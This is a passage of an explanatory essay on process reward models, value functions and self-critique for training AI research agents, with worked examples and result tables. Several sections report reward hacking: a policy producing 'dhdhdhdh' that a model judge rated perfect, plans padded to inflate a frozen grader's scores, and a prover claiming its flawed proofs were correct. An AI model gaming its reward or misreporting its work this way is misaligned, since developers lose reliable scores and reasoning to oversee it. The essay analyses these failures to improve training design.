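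A university with records of 200 finished projects might have 100,000 daily notebook entries but only 200 outcomes. A critic trained on these records could learn to recognise each project and memorise its outcome, and nobody can generate 30 million more projects to prevent this.

VinePPO's solution of finishing the work repeatedly from an intermediate point isn't available either. A microbiologist can't go back to the third month of her project and finish it nine times. An AI agent doing computational research could save its files partway through and continue from them repeatedly, but each continuation might take weeks of computing.

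Researchers also face situations that differ from past ones in important ways. A critic may have learned that failed controls usually lead to failed projects, but not that a particular failed control reveals a new effect. The introduction to *Eric Jang* lists escaping dead ends and choosing the next question among the parts of AI research that language models still handle badly. A good value function would help with both.

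Records of human projects are also limited because they show what happened when people continued the work. An AI agent might fail at a project that a person could finish, or succeed quickly where a person would give up. GPT-5's poor predictions suggest that a critic would need results from the agent it was judging.

Questions that have already been answered could partly solve this problem. A developer could give an agent the evidence that Krebs had in 1933 and tell only the critic that the answer was glutamine. The critic could then judge each experiment by whether it led towards the known result, as it did with the solved Sudoku grid. The agent might learn habits that also work on open questions. But a language model has probably read about Krebs's discovery, so the developer would have to make sure it was doing the research and not remembering the answer.

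## Process reward models

A critic usually learns alongside the policy. Developers can also train a separate model beforehand, called a process reward model, to score each step of an attempt. The closest counterpart in a laboratory is a supervisor who comments on every entry in a student's notebook.

### Three meanings of a good step

If he writes "good" beside an entry, he may mean that she did the work correctly. He may also mean that the project will probably succeed, or that it is more likely to succeed than it was the day before. A step score can likewise measure correctness, promise (the probability of success from this point on) or progress (the change in that probability). If V(s) is the probability of success before a step and V(s′) the probability after it, then

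promise = V(s′) and progress = V(s′) − V(s).

A developer can estimate how promising a partial solution is by having the model continue it repeatedly and measuring how often it succeeds, as VinePPO does. In an invented example, a language model has a 0.50 chance of success before it starts.

| Step | Correct? | Successful continuations | Promise | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | Yes | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0 |
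| Finds a useful substitution | Yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Multiplies out every bracket | Yes | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Drops a minus sign | No | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.125 |

The third step contains no error, but it produces a long expression that the model usually mishandles. Six of eight continuations succeed before the step and two of eight after it, so promise falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and progress is −0.50. A reward for correctness would score this step the same as the substitution. A reward for progress would penalize it more than the dropped minus sign, which lowers promise only a little because the attempt was already likely to fail.

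Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. The standard error of the difference between 6 of 8 and 2 of 8 is about 0.22, so the fall of 0.50 is probably real, but the fall of 0.125 could easily be chance.

### A value function under another name

Suppose a developer trains a model on such counts. Each continuation gives a label y of 1 for success or 0 for failure, the model makes a prediction f, and training reduces the average of

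−y ln f − (1 − y) ln(1 − f).

This average is smallest when f equals the average of y, which is 0.75 after six successes in eight. With enough continuations, the average of y is the probability of success from that point. If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer, that probability is the value of the partial solution. The developer has therefore trained a value function, and progress is its temporal-difference error with γ = 1 and no outside reward.

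Promise and progress have different effects when used as rewards. If a model is rewarded for promise at every step, four steps at 0.75 give it 3 points and eight give it 6, so it can gain by padding its solution. Rewarding correctness has the same fault, because a model can always add another true statement. Rewarding progress avoids this problem because rises and falls in promise cancel, as in Ng and colleagues' harmless bonuses.

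### From human labels to automatic ones

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of label on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For one reward model, each step's label was whether the solution's final answer was right, so the model learned to predict whether a partial solution would lead to a right answer. For the other, people marked the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before it counted as correct and later ones as incorrect. Their marks produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

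A language model with 70 billion parameters then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers used the reward models to choose among them. They also asked people to look for faulty reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer.

| Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
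| Human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The human labels made little difference, and raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. The 3.5% in the last row would be 0.5% if an error counted only when both raters found it, and 6.5% if one rater was enough. Surprisingly, the outcome model's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. On short problems, correctness and promise may nearly coincide, because a model that has made no mistake so far will usually reach the right answer.

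When a model was trained on final answers alone, without worked solutions, 12.4% of its correct answers still contained faulty reasoning. Training it on the outcome model's scores instead reduced this to 5.5%.

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI scaled up human step labels on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. A verifier trained on outcome labels gets credit for approving a flawed solution that reaches the right answer by luck, while one trained on step labels gets credit only for matching the human judgement of each step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome labels at about 8%, and *TextualVerifier* (2025) puts the accuracy with step labels at 78.2%.

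Having people check competition mathematics line by line is expensive. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at DeepSeek, replaced the human checkers with the counting method. They had a small model finish each solution eight times from every step, and labelled a step good if at least one continuation reached the right answer.

This rule hides most of the change in the worked example, because both the substitution and the multiplication would count as good. If a continuation succeeds with probability p, a step gets a good label with probability

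1 − (1 − p)⁸.

If a step is labelled good when at least one of eight continuations succeeds, a step with a 75% chance of success per continuation almost always gets a good label. A step with a 25% chance gets one 90% of the time, and a step with a 5% chance about a third of the time. More continuations make weak steps even more likely to be labelled good, which fits Wang and colleagues' comparison of the labels with human judgements of 160 steps. The two agreed on 86% of steps with four continuations per step, and on fewer with more continuations. Using the share of successes as the label avoids this problem, but it made no substantial difference to the reward model's performance.

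The step reward model helped with both selecting solutions and training. A 67-billion-parameter model wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Selecting answers by majority vote got 45.4% of the problems right, compared with 45.3% for an outcome model, 47.0% for the step model, and 48.1% for the step model combined with voting. In a separate experiment, training on step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.6% to 33.0%, while training on outcome scores raised it to 31.3%.

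However, the step model became less useful for choosing among the answers of the model it had helped train. Before that training, it chose correct answers more often than majority voting did (37.3% against 35.1%), but afterwards it did so less often (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang and colleagues suggest that it was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model. Its estimates were also out of date, because a partial solution's chance of success depends on which model finishes it.

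*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) scores steps by the change in promise. Suppose one partial solution's promise falls from 0.70 to 0.65 and another's rises from 0.30 to 0.60. A search based only on current promise would choose the first, although its latest step was a small mistake and the other's was a breakthrough. Such a search tends to keep pursuing solutions that already looked good. To learn which steps to repeat, a learner should use the change in promise.

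### DeepSeek's objections

In January 2025, DeepSeek's paper on R1 listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The company said they can help choose between finished answers, but gave three reasons for not using them in large-scale training. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to label reliably, because models make mistakes and human labelling costs too much. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit the reward model's flaws, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing and complicates the process. DeepSeek rewarded R1 mainly for final answers that a program could check, and this became the usual way to train reasoning models.

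The objection about labels is well founded. If each label is right 86% of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step solution has only a 22% chance of being labelled correctly throughout. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) also cites evidence that existing process reward models typically fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. Developers can get more reliable labels where a computer can check the reasoning. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, and uses them to train a model that reads ordinary mathematical prose.

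Later work also supports the objection about reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic flaws without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model is a learned judge that a policy can learn to fool, which brings back the weakness that checkable answers had removed.

Steps are easier to define in some tasks than in others. R1's reasoning can run to thousands of words with no obvious divisions, but an agent that clicks buttons or runs programs produces a clear sequence of actions.

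### Step rewards from final results

PRIME, a method that Ganqu Cui and colleagues described in 2025, needs neither step labels nor a definition of a step. It compares two copies of a language model. The reference copy stays fixed, and the other learns from final results. The score of a complete response y is

r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = Σₜ β ln[π(yₜ | earlier tokens)/π_ref(yₜ | earlier tokens)],

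where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained copy and the reference assign, and β sets the scale. Training raises r for correct responses and lowers it for wrong ones. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the score divides automatically into one term per token.

Suppose β = 1 and a response has three parts. The trained copy assigns the first part twice the probability that the reference does, the second the same probability, and the third a quarter of it. The parts score +0.69, 0 and −1.39, so the total, r, is −0.69. If training has fitted e^r to the odds of a correct answer, the estimated odds are about 1 to 2, or a one-in-three chance of being right, and the last part is what lowers the estimate.

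*BioPRM* (2026) notes that outcome labels yield step rewards only when developers write the reward in a particular form. This form lets them keep updating the copy of the model that scores the steps on the policy's latest attempts, which should make the scorer's flaws harder to exploit. But the method gets no information about the steps beyond what the final answers contain. It spreads the verdict on each answer over the steps that led to it, as temporal-difference learning does.

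*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict how promising each step is for agents that shop on a simulated website, carry out instructions in a grid world, or craft items from a game's recipes. Correctness is a poor measure for such tasks because an agent that clicks the wrong button can go back. The training added a penalty for errors in predicting how much the promise changes between steps.

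For example, suppose the true values after two steps are 0.75 and 0.25. Predictions of 0.60 and 0.10 are each wrong by 0.15, and so are predictions of 0.60 and 0.40. But the first pair gives the correct change of −0.50, while the second gives −0.20, so the extra penalty applies only to the second pair.

Xi and colleagues calculated their labels from temporal-difference errors. In their tests, using repeated continuations instead took 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens and gave worse results. The table shows scores for a 3-billion-parameter model with a search that tried eight actions from each of the eight best partial attempts.

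| Basis of the search | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Promise | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Promise and progress | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Each test had about 100 tasks, so the small differences on BabyAI mean little, but those on the other two tests are large. Progress may not explain all of the gap, because the model that predicted only promise had cruder labels, which gave every step the final reward of its attempt. Still, removing the penalty on changes lowered the results. The researchers also report that training agents was more stable with their model than with the alternatives.

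### A model for data analysis

*PRO-Step* (2026) observes that research on process reward models remains concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, April 2026) tested such models on data analysis, in which an agent answers a question by writing code, running it on data files and reading the output.

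The existing reward models made two opposite mistakes. One was to miss errors that didn't stop the code. For example, an agent claimed to have drawn a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads on a map of deforestation. Its code ran and saved an image without the zone, and the reward model marked the step correct.

The existing models also often gave very low scores to useful exploratory steps, even in attempts that later reached the right answer. For example, another agent looked for a column called "dataset" that didn't exist, so its code stopped with an error message. The agent had learned something about the file and could try again.

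Qiu and colleagues built DataPRM, a model that avoids both mistakes. It can run its own code to inspect the data and query other models about images and documents. It gives a score of 1 to a sound step, 0 to an error that ruins the attempt, and 0.5 to a mistake that the agent can learn from and correct, such as a wrong file path.

To create the labels, the researchers had a large model attempt each question four times and kept the attempts only if the answers differed. A language model labelled the steps and sorted the errors into types. Human experts checked the explanations of these types. The explanations then served as examples for a second language model, which assigned the final scores. In 100 spot checks, its scores matched human ones 86% of the time, the same rate as for Wang's automatic labels, although here the model had to choose between three scores.

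The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on DABStep, a test of data analysis, when each method chose from 16 attempts.

| Method of choosing | Correct |
|---|---|
| Mathematics reward model, 72 billion parameters | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 38.0 |
| DataPRM without running code or the 0.5 score | 38.9 |
| DataPRM without the 0.5 score | 39.8 |
| DataPRM | 40.9 |

DataPRM has only 4 billion parameters, so training on the right kind of task mattered far more than size. Running code and allowing for correctable mistakes each added about one point. On the 78 suitable tasks in ScienceAgentBench, DataPRM chose a successful attempt 25.6% of the time, compared with 23.1% for majority voting, a difference of two tasks.

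For reinforcement learning, Qiu and colleagues combined the final result with the average step score, giving each half the weight:

reward = 0.5 × outcome + 0.5 × average step score.

They also replaced the score of the last step with the actual outcome. A wrong attempt therefore always gets a reward below 0.5 and a right one always gets more, so the agent can't gain by replacing a right answer with a wrong one that has high-scoring steps. Step scores only affect the ranking among right attempts and among wrong ones.

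This ranking lets the agent learn even when every attempt at a problem fails. But the order of the failed attempts then depends entirely on the scoring model, so that model's flaws can distort what the agent learns.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with DataPRM's step scores reached 78.7% on one data-analysis test and 64.8% on another, higher than with training on outcomes alone. Training on outcomes alone also narrowed the range of the model's choices more, and the reward stopped rising after about 200 updates. With step scores, the reward kept rising, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than the test results because the reward included DataPRM's own scores.

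### A model for scientific tools

*Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) describes a model that evaluates agents answering questions in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. The agents can search the web or run scientific software, for example to calculate the properties of a molecule. The training data contains 17,818 attempts with 86,314 labelled steps.

The researchers first ran each tool call. If the code crashed or took more than 300 seconds, or if a search found nothing, the step got a label of 0. For the remaining steps, they had a model continue the attempt several times while another model checked its use of the tools. A step got a label of 1 only if a large enough share of the continuations reached the known answer. Sci-PRM therefore learned mostly to predict whether a step was promising, as a yes or no.

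The wrong column name that earns 0.5 from DataPRM would get 0 under this rule, even if the agent learned from it. The stricter rule suits one purpose of Sci-PRM, predicting whether a tool call is sound without running it. On questions about molecules and proteins, a general model judged steps with 86% accuracy with the tools, which took 283 seconds on average to run, and 51% without them. Sci-PRM reached 76% in less than a second. But an agent that has to learn how an unfamiliar tool works needs to make some mistakes, and labels of 0 discourage them.

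Sci-PRM was better than majority voting at choosing answers, although by a small margin. It also made a good training reward:

| Method | BioProBench | ChemBench | Mol-Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.0 | 60.1 | 37.5 |
| Chosen by majority vote | 64.2 | 64.7 | 42.1 |
| Chosen by Sci-PRM | 66.0 | 66.2 | 44.2 |
| Trained with a learned outcome model | 68.7 | 65.2 | 40.2 |
| Trained with Sci-PRM | 69.6 | 68.9 | 54.6 |

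The 14-point gain on Mol-Instructions, a test about proteins and other molecules, was over a learned model that judged the final result, not a direct check against the right answer, so it doesn't show that step scores beat the kind of reward DeepSeek used. Sci-PRM was also a weak judge of tool use. On F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, it scored 0.83 for steps without tools and 0.56 for steps with them, the same as Google's general model Gemini 3 Flash to two decimal places.

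To choose between attempts, Zhao and colleagues add up the step scores and subtract a fixed penalty for each step. If the penalty is 0.5, four steps that score 0.9 give a total of 1.6, while eight steps that score 0.75 give 2.0, so the longer attempt is chosen even though its steps score lower. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct, which favours short attempts. If each of twenty steps is 95% likely to be correct, the product is only 0.36. Wang and colleagues use the lowest step score, which doesn't fall merely because a solution has many good steps.

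### Plausible errors and useful detours

A reward model scores a step by features that usually go with good work, such as clean code or a confident explanation. A wrong step can share these features, and a wider search is more likely to find one that does. Suppose 2% of attempts are wrong but get the highest possible score. The chance of getting at least one such attempt is 8% with four attempts, 28% with 16, and 73% with 64.

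This may be why some of the mathematics models in Qiu and colleagues' tests got worse when they had more attempts to choose from. One with 7 billion parameters picked a correct answer 29.6% of the time from four attempts and 24.0% from 16. Training applies the same selection for longer, so the policy learns to produce the convincing errors it previously made only by chance. Rewarding a model's visible reasoning may also make that reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is actually doing.

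Detours cause the opposite problem. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. The login page takes it away from the comment page, so a reward for getting closer to the comment page would discourage logging in. They present this as a reason to measure progress as well as promise. But an accurate estimate of promise should already rise when the agent goes to log in, because success becomes more likely.

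The estimate can still be misleading if the agent can't yet use the detour. Suppose the site occasionally accepts comments from visitors, so an agent that stays on the page succeeds 10% of the time. If it goes to the login page, it usually gets lost and succeeds 5% of the time. Progress is −0.05, and training discourages the agent from logging in. An agent that could find its way back might succeed 90% of the time, but this one may stop logging in before it learns how. The student could give up a difficult technique for the same reason, unless her supervisor knows it will help once she has mastered it.

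In research, correctness is much easier to label than promise. *BioPRM* checks each step of a biological protocol for consistency, and a supervisor can do the same with a student's plan before the experiment starts. Either check could prevent a wasted week, but a consistent protocol may still test a question that isn't worth asking. Wang's method of labelling promise requires continuing from the same step many times, which a laboratory can't do, and knowing the right answer in advance.

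Scoring against a fixed answer also excludes an important kind of success in research, which is answering a different question from the one the work began with. Sci-PRM labels a continuation as successful only if it reaches the known answer to the original question. One KEKADA run began with ornithine and ended with glutamine. A reward model that counted only answers about ornithine would have given that run's best steps low scores.

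## Self-critique by language models

After solving a problem, a person works out which parts she did well, which she did badly, and what to change. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that language models have no equivalent of this review. Training on outcomes alone gives every token of a successful attempt the same credit, including the wrong turns.

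Karpathy thinks people use reinforcement learning mostly for motor skills and hardly at all for problems that take thought. If so, both readings of human research skill leave something out, because a review contains more than a reward. The student can see from a temporal-difference error of −0.15 that her prospects got worse, but she can use a note that the solvent alone kills the bacteria to design the next control. She still has to judge for herself which parts went wrong, and if she judges poorly, her notes will be misleading.

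Language models can produce this kind of self-critique in words. Developers can have the model use the critique to revise its answer, in which case a bad critique makes only that answer worse. They can also turn the critique into a reward and train the model on it. A flaw in the critic then affects everything the model does afterwards, and training rewards the model for exploiting the flaw.

### A judge that approved nonsense

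Karpathy described a case of the second kind, in which a model judge scored solutions to mathematics problems. Training went well until the reward jumped to its maximum, as if the model were solving every problem. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge, whose training had included nothing like this, gave the nonsense full marks.

The obvious fix is to add such solutions to the judge's training data with a score of 0. Karpathy expected the new judge to have other weaknesses, because there are endless strange inputs that a network with so many parameters has never seen. He thought repeated fixes would probably make the weaknesses harder to find, but he wasn't sure. He estimated that a model judge might work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. He gave no measurements, and the number surely depends on what information the judge has.

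### Revising an answer

Revision avoids this pressure but has its own problems. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
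|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, which prevented it from changing right answers into wrong ones. With that help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K.

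Suppose a share a of first answers are right, and a review repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones. The new accuracy is

a + (1 − a)r − as,

so reviewing helps only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a). For GPT-4 on GSM8K, a/(1 − a) is about 21. The model would have to repair wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. The better a model already is, the more reluctant it has to be to change its mind.

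Huang and colleagues also questioned the comparisons behind other reported gains. Several copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K by debating each problem and producing nine responses, but a majority vote over nine separate responses scored 88.2%. In one writing task, clearer initial instructions raised the score to 81.8% without any revision, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%.

Newer models do better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them without outside information. In one task, SAT, the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. These values can be very hard to find but are easy to check by putting them into the formula. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions. All figures are percentages of the whole test.

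| Model and test | Repaired | Spoiled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 32.5 | 2.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 14.5 | 0.4 | 78.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 12.8 | 13.3 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 10.6 | 9.3 | 34.2 | 35.4 |

On SAT, reviewing removed about two thirds of the errors on average. On the other tests, the models often introduced nearly as many errors as they fixed. Within BBEH, tasks whose answers were easier to check tended to show larger gains (correlation 0.65), although language models rated how easy each task was to check.

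The 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule, but Huang and colleagues' explanation for it, that models can't properly judge their own reasoning, still fits the tasks where revision fails. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because Stav and colleagues compared a revised answer with a single first answer, so some of the gain may come from using more computation. Comparing the revised answer with a majority vote over the same number of responses would have tested this.

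*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) gives another reason to suspect that much of the gain from self-correction comes from simply trying again. One model detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, so it must often have fixed an answer without recognising that it was wrong. The most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%, presumably because the few it still made were the hardest to spot. Models corrected fewer errors when they received their own guesses about where the error was. Those guesses may improve if models write their reasoning as separate steps. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models then located their errors better, and that self-correction produced a net gain even without outside help.

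### When checking is easier than producing

A critique by the author can add something only if the model judges answers better than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this generation-verification gap as the improvement from giving more weight to the answers a model approves. In the simplest case, the model keeps the answers it approves and discards the rest. If it answers correctly with probability a, approves right answers with probability t and approves wrong ones with probability w, then

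gap = at/(at + (1 − a)w) − a.

If a model gets 40% of answers right (a = 0.4) and approves 90% of its right answers (t = 0.9) and 30% of its wrong ones (w = 0.3), two thirds of the approved answers are right. The gap between this figure and the model's overall accuracy is about 27 percentage points. If the model approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, whether 90% or 10%, the gap is zero and its approval is useless for picking out right answers. For a given accuracy a, the gap depends only on the ratio of t to w.

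Song and colleagues found that Qwen2-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of small Sudoku puzzles, and that selecting the answers it approved raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. Smaller models in the same family showed no useful gain from this selection. Checking a Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

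On trivia questions, the gap was under 1 point for every model in that family, since a model that doesn't know a fact has little basis for judging its own guess. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and found that the models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could recall it. Recognition also held up better than recall when the models were then trained on other subjects. This is compatible with the small gap on trivia, because the experiment supplied the correct answer for the model to judge. A model that can't recall the cure is unlikely to propose it, so it gains nothing from checking its own guesses.

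Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on a new answer to the same question. When asked the question, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they confirmed both the new one and the old one. A model with this fault, used as a critic, could approve a research plan based on a finding that later work has overturned.

Mathematical proofs are harder to check than Sudoku grids because an error can be hidden in any step. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that the strongest models mostly score between 60 and 65 out of 100 at judging proofs and locating the errors. Models have more trouble rejecting invalid proofs than accepting valid ones. One model, gpt-oss-120b, scored above 95 on valid proofs but only 32 on invalid ones. If a critic approved 95% of valid proofs and 68% of invalid ones, filtering a collection that was half valid would raise the valid share only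 to 58%. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models were up to about 25% less consistent than frontier models when they judged the same proof repeatedly, but that better prompts let one of them match Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The gap also limits how long a model can improve by training on the answers it generates and approves. When Song and colleagues repeated this process on GSM8K, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds in both large and small models. The models' answers also became less varied, much as they do under certainty and majority-vote rewards. These models date from 2024, but the reason is general, because the process adds no outside information. The training designs that followed all use some.

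### Grounding a critic in checkable tasks

In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2 partly on the model's own critiques. For requests with no single correct answer, such as one for a clear explanation, the model acted as a critic and judged its own answers against rubrics, or lists of criteria. These judgements served as rewards. Moonshot kept updating the critic using tasks with checkable answers, so that it could improve along with the model it was judging.

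The outside information here comes from one kind of task, but the critic also judges another. Learning from the first could improve its judgment of the second where both require the same ability. For example, a critic that learns to notice an unsupported step in a mathematics solution may also notice one in an essay. But mathematics answers cannot show whether an explanation is tactful or a research question is interesting. On those points, the critic has to rely on the rubrics and the model's earlier training, and checkable tasks would not reveal a mistake.

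### A prover that marks its own proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses two limits of grading by final answers. A right answer can come from wrong reasoning, and a proof often has no final answer to compare. The researchers collected 17,503 math competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs as 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor gaps, or 0 if fatally flawed.

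A second model, the verifier, learned to list the errors in a proof and give it a score. Its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is its score and s is the mathematicians' score. This leaves a loophole. The verifier could correctly give a flawed proof 0 while pointing to an error that isn't there, and still earn the full reward. The researchers therefore had mathematicians mark the verifier's reports as well, and trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the errors in a report were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without any loss of accuracy in the scores, although the meta-verifier itself measured this quality.

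The verifier next served as the reward for a model that writes proofs, which the researchers call the generator. At first, the generator tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. The researchers therefore made it write an assessment after each proof, and set the reward to

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m.

Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the quality of the generator's self-assessment. The following cases assume m = 1.

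| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't find a proof still gets some reward for reporting that it failed. It gets more by fixing the flaws it can find before it finishes, which is close to the review Karpathy described. But the formula doesn't encourage it to express doubt. If there is a 60% chance that the verifier will score a proof 1 and a 40% chance that it will score it 0, the generator's expected reward for accuracy is 0.60 if it scores the proof 1, and only 0.50 if it scores it 0.5. "Honest" also means only that the generator's score agrees with the verifier's. In the second row of the table, the generator may have found a real flaw that the verifier missed, and reporting it lowers the reward by 0.24.

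As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. The researchers had it examine each proof many times and used further checks to confirm the errors it reported. If the checks confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If they confirmed no errors, it got a 1. The researchers sent uncertain cases to the mathematicians or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the mathematicians entirely, and the researchers say its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

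The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own verifier. This took a great deal of computation. The model began by writing 64 proofs of each problem and checking each proof 64 times, then refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Every proof that fully solved a problem passed all 64 checks, and when the model failed, it could usually identify what was wrong. The contest scores don't show how much of the model's success came from rewarding accurate self-assessment and how much from the extra attempts.

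### Research plans graded against published papers

Experts can mark a proof in hours, but finding out whether a research plan works may take months. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, took the missing verdicts from research that other people had already finished. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A language model read a published paper and wrote down the problem its authors had faced, without the solution.
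2. It also listed features that a good plan should have, and another model reduced the list to ten.
3. Qwen3-30B, the model in training, read only the problem and wrote a plan.
4. A frozen copy of the same model compared the plan with the list. The reward was the share of the ten features that the plan handled without breaking any of seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws.

The grader and the author began as the same model, so the grader's advantage came from having the list rather than from better judgement. The list served the same purpose as the solved Sudoku grid that Venkatraman and colleagues gave to a critic. A smaller model trained with a grader that had only the general guidelines satisfied 20.9% of the criteria on a validation set, compared with 29.7% when the grader also had the lists from the papers.

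To test the result, 25 machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research problems. The table shows how often they preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's.

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70% |
| Meets the requirements | 77% |
| Soundness | 73% |
| Likely research outcome | 73% |
| Clarity of what to do | 44% |
| Feasibility | 36% |

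The average overall score rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, and nobody carried out the plans. The result is still good evidence that a model can learn something about planning research without running an experiment. Other language models judged that training on medical papers also improved machine learning research plans by about 15%, so some of what the model learned applies outside medicine.

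The low marks for feasibility come from a flaw in the grader. It rated the plans as more economical as training went on, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that took no part in the training, rated them as less so. After about 120 steps, the two graders' overall scores also diverged. The frozen grader's scores kept rising as the plans filled up with superfluous detail, which may have inflated its scores. The researchers used the version from step 100. That is several times Karpathy's estimate of 10 or 20 steps, probably because a specific list leaves less room for grader error, but the decline he predicted still occurred.

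The lists also reflect the particular solution in each paper. For example, one problem is to improve the documentation of software tools automatically. Its list requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools, which is not mentioned in the problem, so a plan that solved the problem differently would lose the point. Experts judged 84% of the listed features necessary, so this fault may be limited, but it would penalize the most original plans most.

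### Critics that change during training

A frozen critic falls behind the model it judges, as Math-Shepherd's step model did. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (October 2026) has a language model rewrite the rubric for judging an agent as the agent improves. The model reads reports of successful and failed attempts and proposes criteria that the successes meet and the failures don't. It concentrates on failures that no existing criterion caught, and replaces criteria that nearly every attempt meets. The division of attempts into successes and failures grounds this critic, but a criterion can still mislead if it accompanies success without contributing to it. If successful attempts happen to end with a summary, for example, the agent may learn to write summaries.

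Changing the critic can also bring back an old fault. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward against counterexamples before using it. After each repair, it reruns all the earlier cases, as programmers do after changing their code, then freezes the reward while it is in use. If a judge had once approved "dhdhdhdh", every later version would have to reject it. The tests cover only faults that have already come up, so they don't remove Karpathy's main worry about the ones nobody has found.

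### Errors shared by critic and author

A critic has the most trouble finding faults that it shares with the author. In the formula for the gap, w is then close to 1 for the answers the model tends to get wrong. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that checking their own work brought little gain on any task. Models from a different family made better critics. Stronger models were less useful for checking their own work but more useful for checking that of other models.

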